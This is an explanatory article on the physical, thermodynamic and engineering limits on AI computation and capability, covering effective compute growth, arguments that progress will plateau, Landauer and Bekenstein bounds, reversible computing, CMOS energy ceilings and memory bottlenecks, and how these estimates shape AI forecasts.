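# Limits on the physical and learning capabilities of AI, and how estimates of them shape forecasts

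## What it means to say that AI capabilities are bounded

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems for tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as writing software, translating text or proving theorems. The capabilities of these systems are bounded because they run on physical machines, learn from finite data and act in a world that they can only partly observe. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to take some view of where the bounds lie, because a bound that AI reaches in three years would lead to a very different future from one that it reaches in three centuries. Some writers put the ceiling close to human ability, and others see room for improvement by many factors of ten.

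### Terms and units

A *hard limit* is a bound set by physics, mathematics or logic that no design can pass. For example, no signal in a computer can travel faster than light. An *effective limit* is the level beyond which further improvement stops being practical, and it usually lies well below the hard limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a modelling paper on AI systems that help to build their successors, contains an example. Developers can deploy a system only if the existing power supply, cooling, networks and data centres can support the computation it needs, and these may fall short well before any fundamental limit on computation matters. Unlike hard limits, effective limits can change, and a new power station would raise this one.

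The *distance to the limit* is the factor by which something could still improve before it reaches its effective limit. Forecasters usually give it in *orders of magnitude* (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 6 OOMs is a factor of a million. The unit suits quantities that grow by a constant factor each year, because if the rate holds, dividing the distance by the yearly growth in OOMs gives the number of years left. A distance of 6 OOMs takes six years to cover if the quantity improves tenfold a year, and about 34 years if it improves by a factor of 1.5 a year.

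The unit of AI computation is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. As algorithms improve, the same number of operations achieves more, which a count of FLOP doesn't capture. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the gain from better algorithms since a fixed reference date. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of one unit of compute today doing the work of two or more units a year ago.

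*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude (OOM). The estimate is the product of three factors. Better hardware has multiplied the computation a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year for six decades. Spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Algorithms have become about 3 times more efficient each year, so they reach a given performance with a third of the computation. Together these give 11.25, which the report conservatively rounds down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

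Each factor is uncertain, especially the one for algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 1.3 for hardware and the same 3 for algorithms. With spending growth unchanged, the total is 9.75, which is barely different. For algorithms, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked directly for newer models that match older ones with less computation. It found reductions of between 2 and 400 times, with a median of around 10 times a year, but describes the method as quite unreliable. The choice of baseline also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the same sequence of models with three different older algorithms and gets sharply different growth rates. The overall figure of 10 times a year is precise enough for counting orders of magnitude, but probably not for much finer work.

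Effective compute is also only an input, so a bound on it does not by itself establish a bound on capability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute or, under diminishing returns, by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase. Whether capability is bounded also depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) considers a system whose accuracy on some kind of task rises to 100 per cent. Its accuracy can go no higher, but its mean time between failures, another standard measure, goes to infinity at the same moment. A claim that AI is bounded is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is bounded.

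### The argument from finitude

Many arguments that AI progress will soon slow share a skeleton:

1. Every technology has a limit.
2. AI is a technology.
3. The limit is near.
4. Therefore AI progress will soon slow.

The first two premises are nearly undeniable. Even researchers who model an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, accept them. In some of their equations capability reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord, who works on such models at Oxford University, is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. They expect real progress to depart from the equations before then. AI may differ from other technologies in that it can help to improve itself, but self-improvement changes how fast a system approaches a bound and does not remove the bound.

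Yet nothing about timing follows from these two premises. The logistic equation, the standard description of growth that levels off, makes this easy to see. If A is the growing quantity, k its initial growth rate and K its ceiling, then

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

and the relative growth rate is k(1 − A/K). While A is far below K, the second term hardly counts and the curve is almost exponential. Suppose that A starts out growing tenfold a year. Two years before it reaches half of its ceiling, it is still growing at 99 per cent of the initial rate, and one year before, at about 91 per cent. Real growth need not follow this equation, but the lesson is general and it cuts both ways. A smooth exponential trend is poor evidence that no ceiling is near. Equally, the mere existence of K is no evidence that one is. K could be a hundred times today's level or ten billion times, and both premises would hold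 just as well. The conclusion rests entirely on the premise that the limit is near.

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with the example of bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they hit the side of the petri dish. Hartmann assumes that everybody will agree so far, and that the relevant question is when the curve for AI will flatten. He thinks it will flatten as soon as AI reaches our own level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude".

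The strength of Hartmann's case is that he answers each obvious objection. If Moore's law (the long-run exponential improvement of computer chips) runs out, better algorithms might take over. But he argues that better algorithms and more computation only deliver the same models faster unless there is more data to learn from, and developers already train on much of what people have written. AI might generate new knowledge, but that takes experiments, which run at the speed of the physical world, and simulations are only as good as their builders' assumptions. Even if AI could outwit people with the knowledge they already have, it would face a world too complex to predict very far ahead. Hartmann also places the burden of proof on those who claim that growth will stay exponential, because they must rule out every constraint when a single one is enough to end it.

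This argument is serious where the constraints are true bottlenecks, because the tightest one then sets the limit and each additional candidate makes an early stop more likely. It is weaker where one input can make up for another. For example, the factors of effective compute multiply, so a stall in one slows growth without ending it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if spending stopped growing, improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would still cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least 4 a year, or about a millionfold in a decade. That would make AI cheaper but not necessarily smarter, so Hartmann's point about data still holds.

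The point about the burden of proof establishes only that exponential growth ends, and the lowest of five ceilings can still be very high. In a comment under the essay, Thomas Larsen agreed that growth would be S-shaped but expected it to level off at "far stronger than human level". He and Hartmann accept the same two premises but disagree about K, the height of the ceiling.

A more direct way to support the nearness premise is to estimate the distance. *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth*, another post on the same forum, includes such an argument, based on recent hardware trends and a fairly short remaining distance to the ultimate limits of computation. It grants that something other than silicon may one day take over. Whether or not the estimate is correct, it is the right sort of claim to support the conclusion, because one can check it against numbers.

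### Existence, height and timing

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that a limit exists, that it is near human level, and that AI will reach it within the forecast period. The claims need different evidence, and either of the last two can be true without the other. Suppose that effective compute can grow by only 8 more orders of magnitude, and that this would take AI well past human ability. At one order of magnitude a year, AI would still reach the limit within a ten-year forecast. A limit just above human level would make no difference to a ten-year forecast if AI needed thirty years to reach it.

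In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly observes that temperature, space and speed are all finite and infers that intelligence is finite too. In the same paragraph, he asks what evidence we have that the limit is not us, or only a short distance away from us. That is a fair question about how high the limit is, but the finiteness of temperature doesn't help answer it. Humans were presumably the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, which doesn't suggest that we are as intelligent as anything can be. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that superintelligence only has to outperform us and need not be "without limit".

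Kelly makes a stronger argument when he says that intelligence has many dimensions and therefore no single ceiling. A calculator beats people at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. If he is right, the claim that the limit lies near human level has to hold separately for each ability, and his own examples show that it is already false for some. Having many dimensions also doesn't rule out a system that is better in all of them. The Princeton CITP reply gives the example of a professional center fielder in baseball, who runs, throws and hits better than an amateur.

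"Human level" is also ambiguous between one person and many. Genewein and colleagues use *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) for a system at roughly the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks. They reserve *ASI* (artificial superintelligence) for a system that outperforms large groups of experts, such as tens of thousands of them working on a single problem for ten years. Developers can copy software at will and run it faster on better computers. Even if every individual system stopped at human level, collectives of them might surpass any human organisation, so Genewein and colleagues think a plateau near human intelligence is unlikely. It is unclear how well such collectives would work. Hartmann sets the upper limit at a very intelligent person who keeps all of human knowledge in their head, but a million such people might exceed that limit. He answers that the copies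 would need a lot of resources and would still have to wait for actions and measurements in the real world.

### Minimum and maximum

How high a limit lies is hard to establish because the two firmest kinds of evidence each work in only one direction. An *existence proof* is a working example, such as the human brain, and it sets a minimum: the limit lies at least that high. A theorem sets a maximum, because it rules out anything better than a certain value. If m is the best performance that anyone has observed and M the best that a theorem allows, the limit L satisfies

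m ≤ L ≤ M.

A working AI system sets a lower bound on what AI can do, but it doesn't show that the limit is close, since someone may build a better system later. A theorem can set an upper bound, M. Even if M is far above current performance, there may be little room for improvement, because the best performance achievable in practice may fall short of M by any amount.

The gap between a theoretical maximum and what real systems achieve is usually wide. Perhaps the most general maximum comes from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and favours the simpler ones. No agent can earn a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones given more weight. But AIXI is incomputable, so real systems can only approach its performance, and the theorem doesn't establish how close they can get.

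Ord lists several ceilings that AI might meet. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics permits, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best algorithm for the same amount of computation. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Progress may even stall earlier because of weaknesses in the AI that begins the process. No theorem or working example establishes how high any of these ceilings is. Most estimates of the limits on AI likewise rest on engineering judgement, analogy and the extrapolation of trends, which helps explain why competent people's estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

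### Six classes of fundamental limit

The maximum is easier to describe. Genewein and colleagues sort the fundamental limits that would apply even to a superintelligent AI into six classes.

| Class | What it restricts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed, energy cost and density of computation | The speed of light; Landauer's principle (erasing information costs energy); Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation; the Bekenstein bound on the information in a finite space with finite energy |
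| Real time | How fast an AI can learn from processes that it cannot simulate precisely enough | Weather, living organisms, economies, societies |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter are attainable, and how quickly | Some logically possible arrangements need more space or energy than there is; building takes time and resources |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | How well an AI can predict and steer events | Incomplete knowledge; measurements of finite precision |
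| Complexity theory | Which problems are solvable with a practical amount of computation | Problem classes such as P, NP and PSPACE, which differ in the time or memory that their problems demand |
| Logic | What any procedure can decide or prove | Gödel's incompleteness theorems; the halting problem (no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop) |

Some of these limits restrict how fast AI capabilities grow more than how high they can reach. An AI that has to wait for a cell culture to grow may still learn everything it can from the culture, only later. Ord shows that a cap on the growth rate turns explosive growth into ordinary exponential growth but does not by itself stop growth. Other limits are less strict than they look, because bounds from complexity theory often concern the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computation than the worst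 case requires.

Genewein and colleagues caution that these limits do not easily show whether a concrete feat is possible, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. This caveat matters more for forecasting than the list of limits itself. A limit caps how much of a resource is available, but how much a feat requires is often unknown. For example, the Bekenstein bound caps the information in a skull-sized volume, but ruling out brain simulation on that basis would require knowing how much of that information a faithful simulation needs, which nobody knows.

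### Pessimistic about what?

In discussions of limits, a *pessimistic estimate* is one that puts a limit low or near. It is pessimistic about what the technology can do, so it may be very welcome to someone who worries about the risks. For example, the danger Hartmann has in mind is a feedback loop that produces a superintelligence able to kill everyone. He offers his low ceiling as reassurance, because it reduces the perceived risk and gives people more time to adapt. The same ceiling would be bad news for someone who hopes that AI will cure ageing.

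A low ceiling would not remove every danger. Hartmann explicitly sets aside engineered pathogens and media manipulation, which may not require superintelligence. Ord is partly concerned that rapid self-improvement could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond. If AI reached even a modest ceiling within a few months, there would still be very little time for research or response.

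## Physical limits on computation

Every computer is a physical object, so the laws of physics limit how fast it can run, how much it can store and how little heat it can give off. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd (1999) calculated these limits for a hypothetical "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Nobody knows how to build one. But the limits depend only on a few constants of nature, chiefly the speed of light c, the reduced Planck constant ħ and Boltzmann's constant k, so they also apply to technologies not yet invented.

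### Energy limits speed

To compute, a machine has to move from one state to another that is distinguishable from the first. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy sets how fast its state can change, and a system at its lowest energy doesn't change at all. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E (measured from that lowest level) needs a time of at least

Δt = πħ/2E

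to reach a fully distinguishable state. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd counts all the energy in the laptop's mass, E = mc² or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and gets 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total. With a thousand times as many logic gates (the components that carry out single logical operations), each gate has a thousandth of the energy and runs a thousandth as fast.

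Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s. For one kilogram, his formula, mc²/h (where h = 2πħ), gives 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second, a quarter of Lloyd's figure. According to Lloyd, critics objected that Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus-Levitin theorem is a sounder basis for the limit, although the factor of four between the two figures hardly matters at this scale.

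These formulas refer to the energy a computer contains, which the computer need not consume. In principle, a battery could supply the energy for an operation and get it back afterwards.

### Energy and size limit memory

Jacob Bekenstein found that a region of radius R with energy E can hold at most

I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits of information. Roughly, this is because a particle or wave fits into a small region only if its wavelength is short, and a short wavelength takes a lot of energy, at least about ħc/R. An energy of E is therefore enough for only about RE/ħc of them. For the ultimate laptop, with a radius of five centimetres, the bound is about 10⁴² bits.

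Lloyd gets a much lower figure, 2 × 10³¹ bits, by counting the states available to a litre of radiation with the same energy. Laptops of his day stored about 10¹⁰ bits. The two methods agree only at the density of a black hole. If the kilogram were compressed into a black hole, it would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and store 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly as much as Bekenstein's formula allows. It would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, because speed depends only on energy.

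### Distance sets delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 2R/c to cross a computer of radius R. Light crosses ten centimetres in a third of a nanosecond. In that time each bit of the ultimate laptop could flip about ten billion times, so its parts would have to work largely independently of one another.

Current computers already operate close to the limit set by the speed of light. Light travels only ten centimetres during one clock cycle of an ordinary 3-gigahertz processor, and a signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a building 300 metres wide. This limits how quickly the parts of a computer can exchange results, but doesn't by itself limit how much they can compute in total. It matters most for tasks whose steps must be done in sequence.

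### How much of this is usable

The ultimate laptop also shows how far a hard limit can be from anything practical. To use its full memory, it would have to turn all its matter into radiation at almost 600 million degrees, a state Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors fast enough would take an energy flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun gives off.

Lloyd estimates that a laptop made of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Requiring that the machine not explode therefore lowers the limit by more than ten orders of magnitude, and serious problems remain. For example, going through a memory of 10²³ bits one bit at a time would take thousands of years at 10¹² bits per second.

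*MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) summarizes the magazine's October 2026 analysis of how far today's computers are from their physical limits. It reports a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude for speed but less than 6 for energy. The speed figure roughly matches a comparison of Lloyd's laptop with a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. The analysis describes the speed gap as the least bridgeable, so the figure does not imply 35 orders of magnitude of room for growth. The energy limit is much closer and deserves most of a forecaster's attention.

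### Landauer's limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. To erase a bit is to force it into a known state whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible pasts lead to the same present. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states in this way. The information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules. This raises their entropy by at least k ln 2, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat.

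John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must release this much heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information have to. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the input can always be worked out from the output. AND loses information because it outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

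At room temperature, a 100-watt computer can erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits per second. If each operation erases one bit, its maximum speed is 28 orders of magnitude below that of the ultimate laptop. For any computer that erases information as it works, supplying power and removing heat become problems long before the Margolus-Levitin limit does.

Cooling a computer lowers the minimum total energy needed to erase a bit only where the surroundings are cold too, as in deep space. The minimum is proportional to temperature, so erasing a bit at 4.2 K, the temperature of liquid helium, takes 71 times less energy than at room temperature. But a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to cancel the saving exactly. Physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem estimate that a superconducting memory bit can work at about five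 times Landauer's limit at 4.2 K. According to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, the estimate relies on simulations and not on a measured erasure, and one of the three peer reviewers recommended against the final version of the paper. The university's claim of a million-fold advantage over conventional computers leaves out the energy used for refrigeration.

### From erased bits to operations per joule

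Forecasters need this limit in FLOP per joule (FLOP/J). Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, makes the conversion as follows:

1. At Landauer's limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits.
2. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so it loses 8. Adding a little for intermediate steps gives about 10.
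3. Dividing the first number by the second gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J.
4. Today's chips reach about 10¹³ FLOP/J, which leaves a factor of 3 million, or about 6.5 OOMs.

Forethought cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that only about 2 of these orders of magnitude are available within the current chip paradigm.

The second step is the weakest. It counts only the information that must be lost between input and output, but real circuits also erase intermediate results. Long multiplication of two 8-bit integers, for example, produces 64 one-bit products before any addition. Floating-point numbers need fewer because only some of their bits are multiplied, but moving data and controlling the circuit add to the total. Erasing 100 bits seems quite possible, and 1,000 is not absurd.

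| Bits erased per operation | Limit in FLOP/J | Gap from 10¹³ FLOP/J | Years to close the gap at 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 OOMs | 37 |
| 100 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 OOMs | 31 |
| 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 OOMs | 25 |

The growth rate in the last column is only an illustration. Even if Forethought's figure of 10 is too low by a factor of 100, chips could still improve 30,000-fold before reaching Landauer's limit, though they may reach it about a decade sooner.

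One can also compare the switching energy of a single transistor with Landauer's limit, which avoids counting erased bits per operation. Physics World puts the energy of one switching event in a modern chip in the femtojoule range (10⁻¹⁵ joules). One femtojoule is about 350,000 times Landauer's minimum, a gap of 5.5 OOMs, which fits the "less than six" in the summary of MIT Technology Review's analysis. A chip that achieves 10¹³ FLOP/J uses 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, enough for about 100 switching events at one femtojoule each. If each event erases one bit, the second row of the table is the best guide to circuits that work like today's.

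The figure for today's chips is also uncertain. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) assumes an effective 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J in estimating the energy used to train two language models. Using this figure would widen every gap in the table by 1.6 OOMs. Better use of existing chips could close part of that difference, even if the chips themselves got no closer to Landauer's limit.

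### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erases nothing could in principle stay below it. Bennett and Landauer write in *Limits of Computation* that "there seems to be no minimum" amount of energy needed for each logical step.

Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations alone are enough for any computation. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if both are 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Unlike an ordinary AND gate, the Toffoli gate also keeps the inputs, so no information disappears.

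However, the inputs and intermediate results pile up, and erasing them at the end would still release the heat. Copying the answer into blank memory and then running the computation backwards avoids this, because it returns everything else to its starting state. The simplest version doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to hold every intermediate result. Overcoming Bias' *Slowing Computer Gains* describes a more efficient scheme that Bennett published in 1989. Additional processors clear the intermediate results in the background, so the computation takes no longer than before. The extra processors and memory grow only with the logarithm of the running time.

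The larger drawback of reversible computing is its low speed. Reversible gates have to switch slowly and smoothly, and the number of bits a gate erases per operation is proportional to its speed. A gate that runs at a tenth of the speed uses a tenth of the energy per operation, so it draws a hundredth of the power. The same power supply can then run 100 times as many gates, which together do ten times as much computation. Using a thousandth of the energy per operation that Landauer's limit requires for ordinary computing would take a thousand times as many gates to maintain the same total speed, or a million times as many to make full use of the same power. Reversible computing therefore makes sense only if gates become extremely cheap compared with energy.

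Correcting errors sets a further minimum on the heat a computer releases. When noise flips a bit, the computer has to correct it and get rid of the unwanted information, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per error. This adds little heat if errors are rare. With one error in a billion operations, the minimum is a billion times lower than if every operation erased a bit. But at extreme speeds even rare errors can release too much heat. Lloyd calculates that the ultimate laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations.

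Lloyd reports that engineers had already built reversible electronic circuits that gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. Landauer's limit is thus a hard limit on erasure, but not on computation in general. Forethought says that reversible computing could go beyond its estimate. Anyone who treats 6.5 OOMs as a ceiling is making an engineering judgement that reversible computing will remain impractical, which may well be right for the next few decades.

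### Energy limits on intelligence

All these limits apply to computation. Two recent papers, both prompted by how little power the brain uses, try to connect energy directly to intelligence.

Takahashi and Hayashi propose two measures in bits per joule, one for learning and one for control. For learning, let Z be the hidden structure of an environment, such as the rules of an unfamiliar game, and let W be the internal state of the AI system. The amount learned is

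ΔI = I(W after; Z | W before),

the information about Z that the system's state contains after learning and did not contain before. For control, they use the amount of information that a system's actions can pass on to its later observations. A system that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has three bits of control.

Their main result is that under certain conditions

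ΔI ≤ Q/(kT ln 2),

where Q is the heat released during learning. The proof combines two facts. The system learns about Z only through data, so it cannot gain more information about Z than about the data. And an earlier theorem on the thermodynamics of learning limits how much information it can take from the data for a given amount of heat. At room temperature the bound is about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule, which is simply Landauer's limit again. For control, Takahashi and Hayashi only suggest that a limit of the same order is plausible.

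The bound on learning holds for a system that reuses its memory and whose entropy stays the same on average. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that without such conditions there may be no bound. If the system is given blank memory, it can copy Z into it reversibly and release as little heat as one likes, though releasing none would take unlimited time. Preparing the blank memory takes the energy that this calculation leaves out.

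Because the results depend so much on the accounting, Takahashi and Hayashi call Landauer-scale figures "conceptual yardsticks" and recommend their measures mainly for comparing systems under the same conventions. Their example compares two language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The larger model predicts text better, which saves about 0.45 bits per token, or word fragment. Over a billion tokens it saves 450 million bits, and training it takes an extra 4.4 billion joules. That is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below the bound.

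Forecasters can't use that gap as the distance to the limit, because the saving in the example is only a stand-in for ΔI and grows with the amount of text. If Takahashi and Hayashi had chosen a trillion tokens instead of a billion, the same two models would have scored 100 bits per joule. They attribute the diminishing returns in today's training to algorithms and engineering losses, with thermodynamic limits playing no significant part.

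Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, defines intelligence I as a weighted sum of a system's scores on a finite set of tasks, and divides the system's power consumption P by it. The central assumption is that intelligence is at most proportional to the number N of irreversible operations, so that I ≤ αN for some constant α. If each of these operations uses F times Landauer's minimum and the system runs for a time τ, then

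P/I ≥ F kT ln 2/(ατ).

Better hardware lowers F, and better algorithms raise α. Perrier derives two more inequalities, one for a system's intelligence per watt and one for how much intelligence it can gain per unit of energy by restructuring itself. But as printed, both add a quantity per unit of time to a pure number, so it is hard to get a numerical limit from them.

Perrier supports the central assumption by arguing that planning involves comparing possible futures, and that merging or forgetting them is irreversible. Bennett's result casts doubt on this, because a reversible computer could do the same planning, keep the rejected futures in memory and later undo the steps that produced them. N would then fall while the scores stayed the same, and no single value of α would hold for all machines. Perrier acknowledges that it is unclear how far the approach generalises, and expects F to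 be far above 1 in practice. The paper does not estimate α, so the inequality does not yet imply a minimum number of watts for human-level intelligence or any other level.

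## Limits on chips, energy and heat

Closing the gap of about 6.5 orders of magnitude between today's chips and Landauer's limit would take an ideal machine that nobody knows how to build. Real chips use CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) circuits, which store and move information as electric charge and reach practical limits much sooner. Forecasters also have to consider how many chips the world can power and where the heat will go.

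### A ceiling for CMOS chips

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the ceiling for this technology at about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. They chose four-bit numbers because shorter numbers take less energy, and AI training seems to tolerate them. Their starting point is a list of what different operations cost in a modern chip, in femtojoules (fJ, 10⁻¹⁵ joules):

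| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 fJ |
| One 16-bit floating-point operation | about 150 fJ |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 600 fJ |
| Reading one bit from external memory (DRAM) | about 5,000 fJ |

Nearly all of this energy goes into charging transistors and wires, which lose it as heat when they discharge. Ho and colleagues ignore leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are idle, because modern fin-shaped transistors leak about 50,000 times less than older designs. At the older rates, the 80 billion transistors of Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip of 2023, would lose 520 watts to leakage.

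For transistors, the energy per operation is the energy per switch times the number of switches. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for each switch, and switching reliably takes one or two orders of magnitude more, so each switch takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. A four-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any time. An operation therefore takes at least 30 switches, and up to 3,000 with control circuits and other overheads.

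The energy for the wires is

E = C × L × N × V²

where C is the capacitance per metre (how much charge a metre of wire takes up per volt), L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per operation and V the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires but barely change C, which stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Thinner wires have more resistance and carry signals more slowly, and better insulation could lower C by a factor of four at most. This is why wires have taken a growing share of the energy as transistors have shrunk.

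| Quantity | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ F/m | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ F/m |
| L | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| N | 30 | 3,000 |
| V | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy because switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage. In theory transistors can switch at 0.036 volts, but an "on" transistor would then carry only about four times as much current as an "off" one, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

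With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. Together they would allow just under 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead draw values at random from all the ranges, thousands of combinations in effect, and average the results. In most draws one of the two costs is well above its midpoint and dominates the total, which pulls the average down to 4.7 × 10¹⁵. The standard deviation is 0.7 OOMs, or a factor of five in each direction. The ranges themselves are far wider: the wire formula alone allows anything from about 2 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁹ operations per joule. (The published table has 1.3 × 10¹⁸ at the upper end, but the inputs multiply out to ten times that.)

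The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so they count each of these as 16 four-bit operations. On that basis, they estimate a 50 per cent chance that improvement will stop by the time chips are 207 times as efficient as the H100. One standard deviation either way gives 40 to 1,000 times. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000. At that pace, chips would be 40 times as efficient as the H100 after about 14 years, 207 times after 21 and 1,000 times after 27.

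The estimate applies only to conventional CMOS and excludes reversible circuits, optical connections, analogue computing, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside memory.

### How much of the factor of 200 is gone

Efficiency figures for newer chips often overstate the improvement because they count operations on shorter numbers. Forethought's figure of 10¹³ FLOP/J for early 2025 is seven times the H100's 16-bit figure, but most of that difference probably comes from counting these shorter operations. The H100's successor, the B200, performs 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, according to Nvidia's specifications. That is 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100, which leaves room for a further improvement by a factor of about 130.

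Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 generation, seems to be no more efficient than the B200 at 16-bit operations. Its specifications list 4 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second, and press reports put its power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts. Like for like, chips have therefore covered less than a tenth of the distance in orders of magnitude, and they are behind the trend of a doubling every 2.7 years.

In four-bit operations, however, Rubin is still about 300 times below the ceiling, since the B200 performs about 9 × 10¹² per joule and Rubin perhaps twice as many. This gap is larger than 207 because the earlier figure counted each 16-bit operation on the H100 as 16 four-bit ones, whereas the B200 performs only four for each 16-bit one. Some of the remaining improvement may therefore come from circuits that process short numbers more efficiently.

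### The cost of moving data

The ceiling applies only to arithmetic, but AI chips also spend much of their energy and time fetching numbers. Ho and colleagues base their wire lengths on the arithmetic unit alone, so their estimate is optimistic for a whole computer.

Reading one 16-bit model parameter from external memory takes about 80,000 fJ, as much energy as 500 arithmetic operations. When a language model generates text for a single user, it uses each parameter it reads in only two operations per word fragment, a multiplication and an addition, so nearly all the energy goes into reading memory. If the same system serves a thousand users at once, it can perform 2,000 operations with each parameter it reads, and arithmetic then uses more energy than memory.

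The energy used to read memory would be an even bigger problem near the CMOS ceiling. A four-bit operation would take 0.2 fJ, while reading a four-bit number from today's memory would take 20,000 fJ, enough for nearly 100,000 operations. Unless memory improves too, few workloads could come close to the ceiling.

Memory speed can also limit AI training. According to Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, written in the GPT-4 era, the rate at which DRAM delivers data rose 30-fold in 20 years, while computing speed rose 90,000-fold. By the article's calculation, if memory speed were the limit, training computation could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. This might mean "getting GPT-5 in 2040", though OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

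A version number is weak evidence, but the calculation is also flawed, because each additional chip comes with its own memory, so a larger cluster can read more data per second in total. The Asterisk article did mention some ways around the bottleneck, including stacked memory and FlashAttention, a method that reads memory less often and tripled the training speed of GPT-2. The article forecast growth of two to three orders of magnitude by 2030 if such methods eased the bottleneck by a factor of ten or more.

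### Dettmers's case against AGI

Memory is central to Tim Dettmers's much-discussed engineering argument that AI progress is about to stall. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, criticizes people for treating AI as a pure idea when computation is physical. He argues that moving data is the bottleneck, that GPUs (the chips that run most AI) no longer improve meaningfully, and that linear progress takes exponentially growing resources. He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

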